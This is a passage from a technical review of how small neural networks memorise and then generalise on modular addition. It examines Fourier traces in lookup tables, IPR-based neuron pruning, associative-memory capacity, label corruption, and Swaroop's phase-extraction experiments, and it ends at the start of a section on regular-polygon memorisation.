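The table also behaves as the network did during memorisation. The five key frequencies hold 10/113 of the 30%, or 2.7% of the table's energy. Deleting them lowers the correct score on a training pair from H to 0.97H, so the excluded loss hardly changes. Even deleting all 56 frequencies of the trace would leave about 0.70H, enough to answer every training pair correctly. On unseen pairs, the same deletion would give the right answer the lowest score, so accuracy would be 0%. Poor accuracy on unseen pairs after removing the rule can therefore be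 an artefact of the subtraction.

Real memorisers differ from this ideal in several ways, which change the size of the trace.

| Contents of the lookup table | Share of energy in functions of a + b − c | Value at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, zeros elsewhere | ρ | 30% |
| The same, with a share ξ of wrong labels | about ρ(1 − ξ)² | 15% at ξ = 0.3, 1% at ξ = 0.8 |
| Correct answers, random answers on unseen pairs | about ρ² | 9% |
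| Correct answers to training pairs and their mirror images | about 2ρ − ρ² | 51% |
| Random scores | about 1/p² | 0.008% |

Wrong labels weaken the trace because they lower the average at d = 0 from ρH to ρ(1 − ξ)H and spread the difference over the other 112 values of d. Random answers on unseen pairs leave the average at d = 0 nearly unchanged but raise the total energy from ρp²H² to p²H². Including mirror images raises the share because the table then answers more pairs. The trace disappears with completely random labels, which is another reason to use networks trained on them as a control.

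The second row at ξ = 0.3 corresponds to Swaroop's noisiest network, where each wrong label was drawn uniformly from the other 96 answers. Even with 30% of the labels corrupted, a lookup table for those data would have about 15% of its energy in the form of the rule, so plenty of the rule remains in what the network has to store. The calculation concerns only outputs, so it doesn't explain the matching phases that Swaroop found in the weights.

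### Weak waves, high loss and perfect accuracy

Projecting the lookup table onto functions of a + b − c gives the right answer a score of ρH and every other answer 0, for both training and unseen pairs. The projected table gives the correct answer for all 12,769 pairs, although the original table had no information about roughly 8,900 of them. The researcher supplied the rule through the projection, which averages over pairs with equal sums.

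Keeping only the five key frequencies also gives perfect accuracy, but the scores are small. Each wave has an amplitude of 2ρH/p, so the right answer scores 10ρH/p, or 0.027H. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 places away and scores 0.014H. With H = 15, which gives a training loss of about 0.00003, these scores are 0.40 and 0.21. Differences this small barely affect the probabilities, so the restricted loss is 4.34, not far below the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

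(Nanda and colleagues project each answer's grid separately, so the scores also vary with the number of training pairs for each sum. This changes the figures only slightly.)

Restricted loss is therefore a good test for strong waves but can easily miss weak ones, so a network can have a high restricted loss during memorisation and still have a trace of the rule in its outputs. Each of the five waves in the lookup table has an amplitude of 0.08. To reach the finished network's restricted loss of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, five waves of equal amplitude would each need an amplitude of about 7, roughly ninety times as much.

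Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on amplitude. As Mehendale and Chopra point out, it only checks which output is largest. Their example is a two-layer network that squares its hidden inputs and has learned addition mod 97. By a fifth of the way through training, the number of first-layer directions needed to keep 99% of its test accuracy had fallen from about 110 to 65, out of 128, as the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer grew. The number needed to keep the outputs within 10% had barely changed, at about 122. Someone looking only at accuracy would have thought the network had become much simpler.

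This weakens one of the arguments in Nanda and colleagues' paper. They also plot accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and take it as evidence that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise. But a lookup table would score close to 100% on that measure as soon as it held the training set. The rise in excluded loss is better evidence for their account, because a table loses only 2.7% of its score when the key frequencies are removed. The fall in restricted loss is also better evidence, because it reaches values that a table's weak waves could not produce.

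The same caution applies to label corruption. Liu and Lu trained with ρ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.8, so about 1,280 of the roughly 6,400 training labels were correct. The other 5,100 or so were spread over 112 wrong values of d, at about 46 each. The correct value still has by far the highest count, so the projection of a lookup table built from these data would also answer every pair correctly. In principle, this holds until ξ reaches 112/113, apart from chance fluctuations.

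Near-perfect accuracy after filtering is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the rule. This problem does not directly apply to Liu and Lu's result, because they filter each neuron's weights rather than the outputs. The filtered weights still have to produce the answer through the ReLU, which projecting the outputs does not require. Liu and Lu acknowledge that the outputs of the filtered network and of the remainder do not add up to those of the original, and that their method requires knowing the task's structure in advance. Excluded and restricted loss avoid the first problem because splitting the logits is linear, but they also require knowing the structure in advance.

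The share of variance that the waves explain is more informative than accuracy. For the finished transformer, a fit with the five key waves explains 95% of the variance. For a lookup table with the same training fraction, the same fit would explain 2.7%, and a fit with all 56 frequencies would explain about 30%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also fits all frequencies, regressing all the logits on waves in a + b − c. Any such figure should be compared with ρ. A table built from the same training pairs would also be a suitable control for the deletion tests.

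Whether real memorising networks have the trace depends on how they behave on unseen pairs. He and colleagues found that test accuracy fell from 5% to 0% while their network memorised addition mod 23, so it did worse than random guessing on unseen pairs. Wrong answers alone don't cancel the trace, though. To cancel it, the network would have to score the right answers on unseen pairs below the others by an average of ρH/(1 − ρ), or 0.43H at ρ = 0.3.

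Lin and Wang's parity task provides a partial check. Its rule has only one wave, so the trace of a lookup table is not split among many frequencies and appears in the restricted logits at its full strength, ρ times the stored scores. Yet the restricted loss stayed near chance even when the networks had already fitted their training data. Either ρ times the stored scores was small in those networks, or their scores on unseen pairs tended to go against the rule and cancelled much of the trace.

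## The view that memorisation is spread over all frequencies

Nanda and colleagues assumed that a memorising network spreads its solution over the whole Fourier spectrum, but their excluded-loss test only partly supported this. A stronger argument is that random labels do not favour any one frequency over another. According to the theory of associative memory, a network can also store pairs along directions that have no pattern. The most direct experimental evidence comes from Doshi and colleagues, who found that non-periodic neurons store the wrong labels in a network that has also learned to add.

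### Random labels favour no frequency

When every training label is random, renaming the inputs gives another table that was just as likely, so training does not favour the order 0, 1, 2, … over any other. For p = 97, every order of the 97 values in a neuron's list is therefore equally likely after training. The list's periodicity score has the same distribution as that of a shuffled copy, and each of the 48 frequencies holds on average 1/48, or 2.1%, of the non-constant energy. If the two inputs have separate weights, one can rearrange the first input, the second input and the answers independently, so a neuron's three lists share a dominant frequency only by chance. These results hold for any network width, activation function or weight decay, but they require labels drawn from all p answers, as in the experiments of Doshi and colleagues. Liu and Lu draw each wrong label from the other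 p − 1 answers, so even at ξ = 1 their labels would avoid the right answer and would therefore still contain a little information about the rule.

Wang and colleagues cover the cases between ξ = 0 and ξ = 1, for early training with small weights. They split the change in the weights into a term from the addition table, which makes single frequencies grow, and an error from the wrong labels and missing pairs. The error averages to zero. The first term is proportional to 1 − ξ, so it still has 65% of its full strength at ξ = 0.35 and vanishes at ξ = 1. In their experiment with ρ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.1, the growth of the 100 neurons with the most concentrated spectra came mainly from correctly labelled pairs and hardly depended on the wrong labels.

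The error averages to zero only over many random tables. A network trains on one table, whose wrong labels stay fixed during training, and it memorises by fitting them. The symmetry argument shows that these errors favour no frequency.

However, the structure of the inputs can still shape the directions in the weights when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) studied networks trained on natural images with random labels. The principal components of the weights aligned with those of the images, which are the directions along which the images vary most. Networks that started from these weights learned new tasks faster. One-hot inputs have no such preferred directions when every number occurs about equally often, so the flat spectrum depends on unstructured inputs as well as random labels.

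The symmetry argument also fails for memorised correct answers, because rearranging one input of a correct addition table makes the table incorrect.

### Storing pairs along arbitrary directions

An associative memory stores pairs of items, such as countries and their capitals, in one grid of weights. Each item has a vector of d numbers. Let vᵢ be the vector of the i-th cue and uᵢ the vector of its answer. Their outer product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a d × d grid whose entry in row r and column s is the r-th number of uᵢ times the s-th number of vᵢ. The memory is the sum of these grids:

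W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ.

Recalling the answer to cue i starts with multiplying W by vᵢ. The result is a sum of the stored answers uₖ, each weighted by the inner product of vₖ and vᵢ, which measures how much the two cues overlap. The score of a candidate answer j is the inner product of uⱼ with this sum, and the candidate with the highest score is the recalled answer.

This example uses random vectors of length 1, with d = 128 and n = 100. Two such vectors are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product that averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√128 ≈ 0.088. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the scores into the parts shown here, with sizes calculated for this example.

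| Part of the score | Right answer | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's overlap with itself | 1 | none |
| Overlap between the wrong and right answers' vectors | none | ±0.088 |
| Overlap between the two answers' cues | none | ±0.088 |
| Interference from the remaining pairs | ±0.078 | ±0.077 |
| Total | 1 ± 0.08 | 0 ± 0.15 |

The interference stays small because its parts have random signs. Each of the 99 other pairs adds or subtracts about 0.088², or 0.0078, from the right answer's score. If the signs were all the same, these contributions would total 0.77, but with random signs the total is about √99 × 0.0078 = 0.078. For a typical cue, the strongest of the 99 wrong answers scores about 0.37. The highest of all 9,900 wrong scores should be near 0.57, and the lowest of the 100 right scores near 0.8. In a Gaussian approximation, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 100,000.

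The scores depend only on the inner products, so rotating all the cue vectors together and adjusting W to match leaves every score unchanged. Waves therefore have no advantage over any other directions. The values of one coordinate across the 100 cues are nearly Gaussian, and their IPR is at the noise level of about 0.02.

Random directions can hold more pairs than orthogonal ones. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 orthogonal vectors, whether they are coordinate axes or waves, so a memory that gave each cue its own orthogonal vector would be full at 128 pairs. For random vectors, Barnfield and colleagues proved that some grid W almost certainly stores all n pairs without error if d² exceeds 2n ln n by a fixed proportion, and that almost certainly no grid does so below that threshold. The plain sum of outer products is enough when d² exceeds 8n ln n. For d = 128, these formulas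 give about 1,160 and 350 pairs. They are exact only in the limit of large d, which neglects the overlaps in the second and third rows of the table. With 350 pairs at d = 128, we should expect those overlaps to cause about two failed comparisons.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) uses such memories to explain how language models could store facts. In its task, a prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and the word "capital", hidden among irrelevant words. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can answer every prompt if the number of parameters in either its attention layer or its hidden neurons grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss is enough to learn the sum of outer products. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal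 Embeddings* (2026) analyses one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent on a finite sample, and finds a similar capacity under certain conditions.

These results show that arbitrary directions are good enough for storage, but they don't show that training would produce them, because the capacity theorems assume random vectors. Nichani and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a large network uses the same item vectors for many purposes and can't tune them for one memory. A modular-addition network does train its input weights, so its item vectors could move to positions that reflect how the items are related, as in geometric memory.

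Modular addition also violates the theorems' assumptions. The theorem for a single grid requires every cue to have its own answer, but at p = 97 and ρ = 0.5 about 48 training pairs share each answer. The theorem for transformers assumes that different relations never share an answer, but if a is the subject and b the relation, every relation has the same 97 possible answers.

The stored pairs also overlap more than random vectors do. With squaring neurons and random input weights, two pairs that share a number, such as (5, 9) and (5, 40), produce hidden activity with a correlation of 1/4, compared with 0 for two pairs that share no number. At ρ = 0.5, each training pair shares a number with about 96 others, so memorising an addition table involves more interference than the worked example suggests.

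### Periodic and non-periodic neurons in the same network

Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 500 squaring neurons on addition mod 97, using a squared-error loss and 2,000 optimisation steps. With half of all pairs used for training (ρ = 0.5) and 35% of those given random labels (ξ = 0.35), about 1,650 of the roughly 4,700 training pairs have random labels. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly.

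A histogram of the neurons' IPRs had two peaks, one low and one high. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the high-IPR neurons perform the addition and the low-IPR neurons store the wrong labels. To test this, they deleted neurons one at a time, in order of IPR.

| Neurons deleted | Wrong training labels | Correct training labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
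| Lowest IPR first | falls steadily | stays high | stays high |
| Highest IPR first | stays high the longest | falls | falls |

When the lowest-IPR neurons were removed first, accuracy on the whole training set levelled off near 65%, the share of uncorrupted labels. The network had therefore lost nearly all the wrong labels and kept the rule. Removing neurons in the opposite order, starting with the most periodic, showed that the network can still fit the wrong labels without those neurons.

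The network had only 500 neurons for 1,650 wrong labels, so it could not have used a separate neuron for each. Each low-IPR neuron must on average serve several labels, as the weights of an associative memory do. Doshi and colleagues also measured networks with widths from 500 to 10,000, averaging over 40 runs, and found that the number of neurons needed for the rule grew more slowly than the width.

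Deleting neurons reveals much less about how a network stores correct answers. When the high-IPR neurons were deleted first, accuracy on the correct training labels fell earlier than accuracy on the wrong ones. The network evidently used the rule for most of the correct pairs and stored the wrong labels as exceptions. A network that hasn't yet learned the rule has to store the correct pairs too, and it may store them differently.

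The low IPRs could reflect the isolated positions of the wrong labels rather than a general way of memorising. For a pair with a wrong label, the logits peaked at both the wrong answer and the right one, and the network reproduced the wrong label only if the peak at the wrong answer was higher. The low-IPR neurons therefore had to raise the logit of the wrong answer at one cell of the table while leaving most other cells alone. A spike at a single cell has equal energy at every frequency, so such exceptions would have a flat spectrum in any case.

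### Networks that correct wrong labels

With more weight decay, the same network instead gave the true sum for many pairs whose training label was wrong, so its accuracy on the training set fell below its accuracy on unseen pairs. Doshi and colleagues call this "inversion" and sort their networks into phases by the two accuracies. The cut-offs below are for ξ = 0.35, and the weight-decay values are for runs at ρ = 0.5.

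| Phase | Unseen pairs | Training labels | Weight decay | IPRs of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | 0 | two peaks |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70 to 90% | 5 | shifted upwards |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | 15 | low peak almost gone |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | none of these runs | no histogram |
| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | 20 | no histogram |

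In the forgetting phase, the network learns the rule and then loses it as weight decay shrinks its weights towards zero. A further phase, confusion, has the same accuracies, but the network never performs well. The cut-off between partial and full inversion is 105% minus the share of wrong labels, ξ. Partial inversion therefore has no range of its own when ξ is 0.15 or less, and the phase boundaries are informative only at higher corruption.

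In partial inversion, deleting the high-IPR neurons raised accuracy on the wrong labels, because the low-IPR neurons still stored labels that the periodic neurons had been outweighing. In full inversion, the same deletion recovered very few wrong labels, because hardly any low-IPR neurons remained. This is good evidence that weight decay removes the stored labels rather than hiding them. It does so late in training, and accuracy on the training set drops from about 100% to about 65% only after the network has learned the rule.

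Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, also shifted the IPRs upwards. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The exact solution for p = 97 needs only 48 non-zero frequencies, so in a network of 500 neurons several can share each frequency and losing one neuron does little harm, whereas the memorisation of wrong labels lacks this redundancy. With very strong dropout, however, the network can neither learn the rule nor memorise all the labels.

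BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's output using statistics from the current batch of examples, led to inversion in another way. At ρ = 0.65 and ξ = 0.2, the histograms with and without it were similar, and many low-IPR neurons remained. But the learned scaling factors were small for low-IPR neurons and large for high-IPR ones, so the non-periodic neurons had little influence on the network's answers. Small batches also contributed, since reducing the batch size increased inversion even without BatchNorm.

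### ReLU networks and transformers

The main results of Doshi and colleagues come from networks with squaring neurons and a squared-error loss, which suit the exact cosine solution. They also found similar phases in two-layer ReLU networks, but these needed more regularisation to learn the rule, and even moderate dropout led to confusion. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. As weight decay increased, their networks went from storing all labels without generalising, to storing them and generalising, to generalising while ignoring the wrong labels.

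The evidence that separate neurons hold the wrong labels is narrower. Doshi and colleagues ran pruning tests only on the two-layer squaring networks. They show that weight decay raises the input-layer IPRs in one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, but they give no IPR histograms for two-layer ReLU networks. BatchNorm also worked differently in the three-layer networks, which kept the wrong labels. Their most periodic neurons tended to be near the output, and the low-IPR neurons at the input remained influential.

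Liu and Lu tested the separation in two-layer ReLU networks with p = 113 and ρ = 0.5. Selecting neurons by IPR improved accuracy on unseen pairs, but much less than keeping every neuron and reducing each to its dominant frequency. Accuracy was still lower when the selected neurons were also reduced to their dominant frequencies. The rule was therefore spread across most of the network, including neurons that a pruning test would discard as memorising. The other frequencies of these neurons reproduced most of the wrong labels, so one neuron can both carry the rule and store labels. This contradicts the idea of separate subnetworks, at least for ReLU, but is consistent with stored labels occupying many frequencies.

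Liu and Lu found a similar result in a transformer when they kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the layer that produces the logits. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, so these labels depended on frequencies outside the top 20. Accuracy on the correct training labels fell only to 98.1%, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. Keeping 20 random frequencies would be a useful control, because removing more than half of the spectrum should reduce the accuracy of any solution that uses all of it.

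In another test, Liu and Lu replaced ReLU after training with its mirror image, which turns positive inputs into zero and makes negative ones positive. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels dropped. ReLU equals |x|/2 + x/2 and its mirror image equals |x|/2 − x/2, so the two networks differ only in the sign of the linear term x/2. Through the output layer, that term adds to each answer's score one amount that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. The network evidently used these amounts to reproduce some of the wrong labels, and an analysis that looks only for waves in a + b would miss them.

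### What a low IPR leaves open

A low IPR shows that a neuron's energy is not concentrated on a few frequencies, but it does not show that the neuron's weights point in an arbitrary direction. An equal mix of ten chosen frequencies has an IPR of only 0.05, so it would fall near the bottom of a histogram, together with noise and single spikes. The mix could still be a carefully arranged pattern, and a spike is a large weight for one particular number. Comparing the low-IPR neurons with shuffled copies would reveal such a mix, and checking the size of their weights for each number would reveal a spike.

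The memorisation phase matters most for this view but has the least evidence. Doshi and colleagues show only one histogram of a purely memorising network, taken from a run with correct labels (ρ = 0.5, weight decay 5) before the network generalised. The IPRs were low then compared with their values after grokking. However, the average IPR rose steadily throughout training, so some periodic structure was probably already forming while the network could only memorise.

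The outputs of a memorising network can't show whether memorisation is spread over all frequencies either. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained transformers with about 12,000 parameters on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The transformers that generalised gave more periodic answers than those that did not. But Ootani calls this partly a matter of definition, because correct answers to modular arithmetic are periodic. An irregular pattern of wrong answers on unseen pairs is compatible with both arbitrary weights and regular ones, like those in Swaroop's ReLU networks.

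## The view that memorising networks already contain the Fourier rule

Swaroop showed that a small ReLU network that fails on nearly every unseen pair can still have weights from which a researcher can build a network that adds correctly. Swaroop concluded that the network already encodes the rule while it is memorising, so later training only sharpens it. The work is a single-author preprint on one task and one architecture. It gives strong evidence that the weights contain regular phases before the network can add, but much weaker evidence about how the network produces its memorised answers.

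### Square waves and matching phases

Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition mod 97, with separate input weights for the two numbers, a training fraction of ρ = 0.3 and a weight decay of 1. Each of the 97 sums had about 29 training pairs. Label corruption ranged from ξ = 0 to ξ = 0.30 in steps of 0.05, with 15 random seeds. Training stopped when accuracy on unseen pairs had not improved for 50,000 steps, or after 500,000 steps. Swaroop analysed each network when it first fitted 99% of its training labels and again at the end of training.

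With correct labels, the finished networks had nearly two-valued input weights, with levels of about +0.45 and −0.45. On average, 68% of a neuron's input weights were within 10% of its upper or lower level, compared with 100% for a perfect square wave and about 30% for a pure cosine. The extra waves that turn a cosine into a square wave were also weaker than in a perfect square wave. At three and five times the base frequency, they reached at most 0.22 and 0.07 of the base wave's amplitude, instead of 1/3 and 1/5. The weights are therefore best described as somewhere between a cosine and a square wave.

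This shape was specific to ReLU. In networks built by hand with random phases, square input waves also give higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU (44% against 37% at 64 neurons) but lower accuracy with a squaring activation (80% against 96%). He and colleagues saw a related effect at p = 23. When they started each ReLU neuron with a single cosine, training added small waves to the input weights at three and five times the original frequency.

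In three networks trained on correct labels, an average of about 233 of the 256 neurons were clearly periodic by the end of training, using a periodicity score of 7.5 as the cut-off. Any cut-off between 6 and 9 gives nearly the same groups. Silencing the remaining neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

The structured neurons satisfied the phase-sum relation at every level of corruption, with a correlation of at least 0.996. But corruption reduced the number of structured neurons, so the correlation at ξ = 0.30 describes fewer neurons than the one at ξ = 0. Corruption also blurred the gap between the two groups.

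### Rebuilding a network from its phases

Swaroop's extraction test replaces the trained weights with ideal waves. For each neuron, it keeps the strongest frequency in the input weights for a and one phase for each of the neuron's three lists of weights. It discards everything else, including all amplitudes and biases. It then rebuilds the neuron from waves of amplitude 1 with that frequency and those phases, and runs the rebuilt network on the unseen pairs without further training. The best version used square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs.

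| Label corruption ξ | Trained network, end | Rebuilt network, end | Trained network, first fit | Rebuilt network, first fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 99.8% | 0.00% | 84.9% |
| 0.10 | 55.2% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 84.0% |
| 0.15 | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.02% | 82.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.40% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% |

All figures are accuracies on unseen pairs, averaged over the 15 seeds. With correct labels, the rebuilt network reached 85.2% when the trained one got almost every unseen pair wrong. The same gap at first fit appeared for every hidden width and modulus Swaroop tried.

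Applying the same procedure to completely random weights gave an accuracy of about 1/97, the same as guessing, so the procedure itself does not supply the rule. It does supply much of the solution: the order of the numbers, the restriction to one frequency per neuron, equal amplitudes and zero biases.

A hand-built network of 256 neurons with random frequencies and random input phases reaches 98.5% accuracy if every output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. The trained network's frequencies and input phases are therefore almost interchangeable with random ones, and the rebuilt network's high accuracy comes from the output phases it takes from the trained network. The extraction result and the phase-sum relation are largely the same finding measured in two ways.

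This also explains how the test can succeed at first fit, when the weights hardly look periodic. In the three networks with correct labels for which Swaroop gives details, no neuron was structured at that point, and the average periodicity score was 2.57, barely above the 2.4 of random lists. At that score, the strongest wave has only about a ninth of the energy of a neuron's input weights, and the extraction discards the rest. But 85% accuracy requires only moderately good phases. Hand-built networks with perfect phases reach 80% with 128 neurons and 94% with 192, so the 256 imperfect neurons did about as well as 150 perfect ones would.

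The phases must also match at frequencies that are not the strongest in every list. At first fit, only 16% of neurons had the same strongest frequency in all three lists. If the three phases in each of the other neurons had come from different frequencies, five neurons in six would have added only noise, and accuracy could hardly have exceeded a few per cent. The three lists probably have roughly matching phases at whichever frequency is strongest for a, even when b or the output has more energy at another frequency.

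A failed extraction doesn't show that the rule is absent. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, learned to add with 99.6% accuracy, but their rebuilt versions, in which all neurons had the same amplitude and no bias, scored 0.8%. In the trained networks, the output phases equalled the sum of the input phases, either exactly or with an extra half-turn. A half-turn inverts the wave, so the two types of neuron cancelled each other in the rebuilt versions. Setting the biases to zero probably removed an essential part of the solution. To produce the term in a + b, a neuron needs an even part, which tanh lacks. A bias supplies one, and the sign of the bias determines whether the resulting wave is upright or inverted.

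### How correct labels align the phases

Swaroop's training data contained plenty of information about the rule. Even at ξ = 0.30, about 20 of the 29 training pairs for each sum had the correct label, and the other nine had wrong labels scattered over 96 answers. Even a lookup table of these labels would show a trace of the rule in its outputs. That trace is not direct evidence of phases in the weights, but the first step of training turns the same regularity in the labels into matching phases.

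Take a squaring neuron with random input weights uₐ and v_b, and suppose that its output weights start at zero. Training then raises the output weight for answer c by an amount proportional to the neuron's total activity on the pairs labelled c, minus a constant that is the same for every answer. If the training set is the complete, correct table, those pairs are (a, c − a) for every a. The part of the activity that involves both numbers adds up to

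2 Σₐ uₐ v_{c−a},

and the rest of the activity adds up to the same total for every c. A sum of this form is called a convolution, and the DFT turns it into a simple product. If uₐ contains the wave cos(wa + φ₁) and v_b contains cos(wb + φ₂), the sum contains

(p/2) cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂).

After a single step, the output weights satisfy the phase-sum relation at all 48 frequencies, although the input weights are still random. He and colleagues derive the same tendency for networks that use the same input weights for both numbers. In these networks, the output phase moves towards twice the input phase at every frequency.

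With ρ = 0.3, each sum covers 29 pairs instead of 97, which adds noise. A rough calculation for 256 neurons with Gaussian input weights suggests that enough of the relation survives for a network rebuilt after one such step to answer about 20% of pairs correctly with ReLU and more than 90% with squaring. Squaring also did better than ReLU in Swaroop's results at first fit, with 100% against 85%.

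The estimate accounts for only part of the ReLU result. By the time a ReLU network fits its training set, its phases match considerably better than after one step, so later steps must have continued to align them. He et al. prove that phases can align early in training, while the weights are still about their initial size and before strong waves form. Their proof covers squaring neurons that start with small weights and one frequency each and are trained on the complete table. Alignment before strong waves would produce the matching phases that Swaroop found at first fit in weights whose spectrum looks like noise.

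Wang and colleagues caution that although a set of waves may be able to represent modular addition, training won't necessarily find that representation. The convolution shows why correct labels favour these phases from the start. Correct labels group together pairs with the same sum, and adding up a neuron's activity over such a group adds the phases, whether or not the network has discovered addition.

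### Why accuracy falls below chance

Guessing would give the right answer on about 1% of unseen pairs, or 68 of the roughly 6,590 in Swaroop's experiments. The networks trained on correct labels got practically none right when they first fit their training data. Networks with no information about the unseen pairs should do better than that, so something must have biased these networks against the right answers.

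A likely reason, though no experiment has isolated it, is that the right answer to an unseen pair never occurs in training with either of the pair's numbers in the same position. For example, 40 + 70 is 13 mod 97, and when 40 comes first, the answer is 13 only if 70 comes second. If that pair is missing from the training set, no training pair that starts with 40 or ends with 70 has the answer 13. About half of the 97 answers do occur with one of the two numbers, so a network that favours those answers will choose a wrong one.

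ReLU networks can easily develop this preference, because the linear part of ReLU lets each number separately raise or lower an answer's score. Pairs that share a number also activate the hidden neurons in similar ways, so storing an answer for (40, 12) raises that answer's score on (40, 70) too.

Wrong labels provide a small check on this explanation, because they can put the right answer next to one of the numbers by accident. For example, a wrongly labelled pair that begins with 40 may have the answer 13. If the explanation is correct, accuracy at first fit should rise slightly with corruption but stay below 1%. Accuracy rises from 0.00% at ξ = 0 to 0.10% at ξ = 0.30.

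The same preference may explain a pattern that He and colleagues observed with p = 23 and ρ = 0.75. In about 1,000 steps, their network memorised the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on those without one fell to zero, below the level at initialisation. It learned those pairs only afterwards. He and colleagues describe this as memorising common data before rare data. The right answer for (5, 9) occurs with 5 only in (5, 9) and (9, 5). If one of these pairs is missing from the training set, the right answer has half the support, and other answers seen with 5 or 9 can outscore it more easily.

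The accuracy of 0.40% is below the 1% expected by chance, which makes the contrast with 95.8% look slightly more dramatic than it is. The below-chance accuracy also shows that a network can score right answers too low while its weights contain phases suited to finding them. A bias against the right answers on unseen pairs would partly cancel the trace that a lookup table has in its outputs, but it would not remove the phases from the weights, and the extraction uses only those.

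### Waves that are present but hardly used

Nanda and colleagues found that, at the end of memorisation, deleting either the key frequencies or any other single frequency from the logits did little harm. Swaroop found usable phases at the corresponding stage. These results come from a transformer and a network with one hidden layer, respectively, but they would be compatible even in the same network.

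One reason is that the waves are weak. In a squaring neuron, the useful term is proportional to the product of the amplitudes of the two input waves and the output wave. A wave with a ninth of a list's energy has a third of the amplitude it would have with all of it. If this is true of all three lists, the useful term has only 1/27 of its full strength, and the neuron's other activity, which is unrelated to that wave, can easily determine the answer. The extraction makes all the waves equally strong and removes all the unrelated activity.

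The other reason is that the waves are spread over many frequencies. Even in Swaroop's finished networks, the neurons' strongest frequencies covered the range from 1 to 48 roughly evenly. With that spread, deleting one frequency from the logits would affect only a small share of the neurons, and deleting five would still leave most of them intact, so a low excluded loss doesn't rule out a weak version of the rule spread over many frequencies.

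Swaroop also ran the extraction with learned biases and amplitudes. Accuracy at the end of training hardly changed and was still 95.1% at ξ = 0.30. At first fit with correct labels, it dropped from 85.2% to 55.2%, which Swaroop attributes to uneven amplitudes and to biases that had not yet become small. But these "learned amplitudes" reflect the overall size of the neuron's weights, not the strength of the wave within them, because Swaroop set the height of each rebuilt wave from the 90th percentile of the positive weights and the 10th percentile of the negative ones. For noise-like weights in which the wave has a ninth of the energy, the rebuilt wave is more than three times as high as the original. Even the 55.2% therefore comes from a network whose waves were greatly strengthened.

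A direct test would leave the trained weights as they are and subtract only the extracted wave from each neuron. If accuracy on the training pairs stayed near 99%, the memorised answers wouldn't depend on those waves. Subtracting random frequencies of equal energy would serve as a control. Swaroop's closest experiment silences the unstructured neurons and shows that the finished network can add without them. That test can't be run at the stage in dispute, when the network first fits the training data, because there are no structured neurons to keep.

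The word "sharpens" also understates how much has to change between first fit and generalisation. In the detailed runs with correct labels, the average periodicity score rose from 2.57 to 14.4, the number of structured neurons rose from 0 to about 233, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to nearly 100%. The phases were largely in place before generalisation, but the waves were too faint to affect the networks' answers, so the networks weren't yet carrying out the Fourier algorithm.

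He and colleagues provide independent support for a stronger version of the view. They describe the weights at the end of memorisation as a "perturbed Fourier solution", in which a single-frequency pattern has begun to emerge in each neuron amid noise at other frequencies. The IPR had already risen significantly by then, whereas the periodicity scores in Swaroop's networks were still close to noise. Differences in training data may explain the contrast. With ρ = 0.75 and shared input weights, He and colleagues' network had seen about 94% of the table, directly or through mirror images. It still failed on the remaining pairs, but its training data were close to the complete table, for which the push towards matching phases has almost no sampling noise.

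### Training on random labels

Swaroop never trained a network on completely random labels. Such labels favour no particular order of the answers, so the phase-sum relation could hold only by chance. A network rebuilt after that training should get about 1% of additions right, the same as one rebuilt from random weights.

The view cannot apply to every memorising network. A large enough network can memorise a table of random answers, and its weights will then contain no rule for addition, because there was none to learn. Any early version of the Fourier rule must therefore come from the correct answers a network memorises, not from memorisation itself.

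The levels between ξ = 0.30 and ξ = 1 would be more informative, because the data follow the rule less and less over that range. If the phases come from adding up activity over pairs with the same label, rebuilt accuracy should decline steadily as correct labels become rarer, and it should recover when ρ increases at the same ξ. The decline may be slow, since Liu and Lu's filtered networks still added almost perfectly at ξ = 0.8, with about 1,280 correct labels. In Swaroop's smaller training sets, ξ would have to exceed 0.5 before the number of correct labels fell that low.

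## The view that memorised examples form regular polygons

Random labels do not favour waves along the order 0, 1, …, p − 1, but waves could still appear in the positions that a network gives to whole training examples. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that a very small network placed its memorised examples at the corners of a regular polygon, where the coordinates are cosines and sines.

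### Squeezing 10,000 features through two numbers

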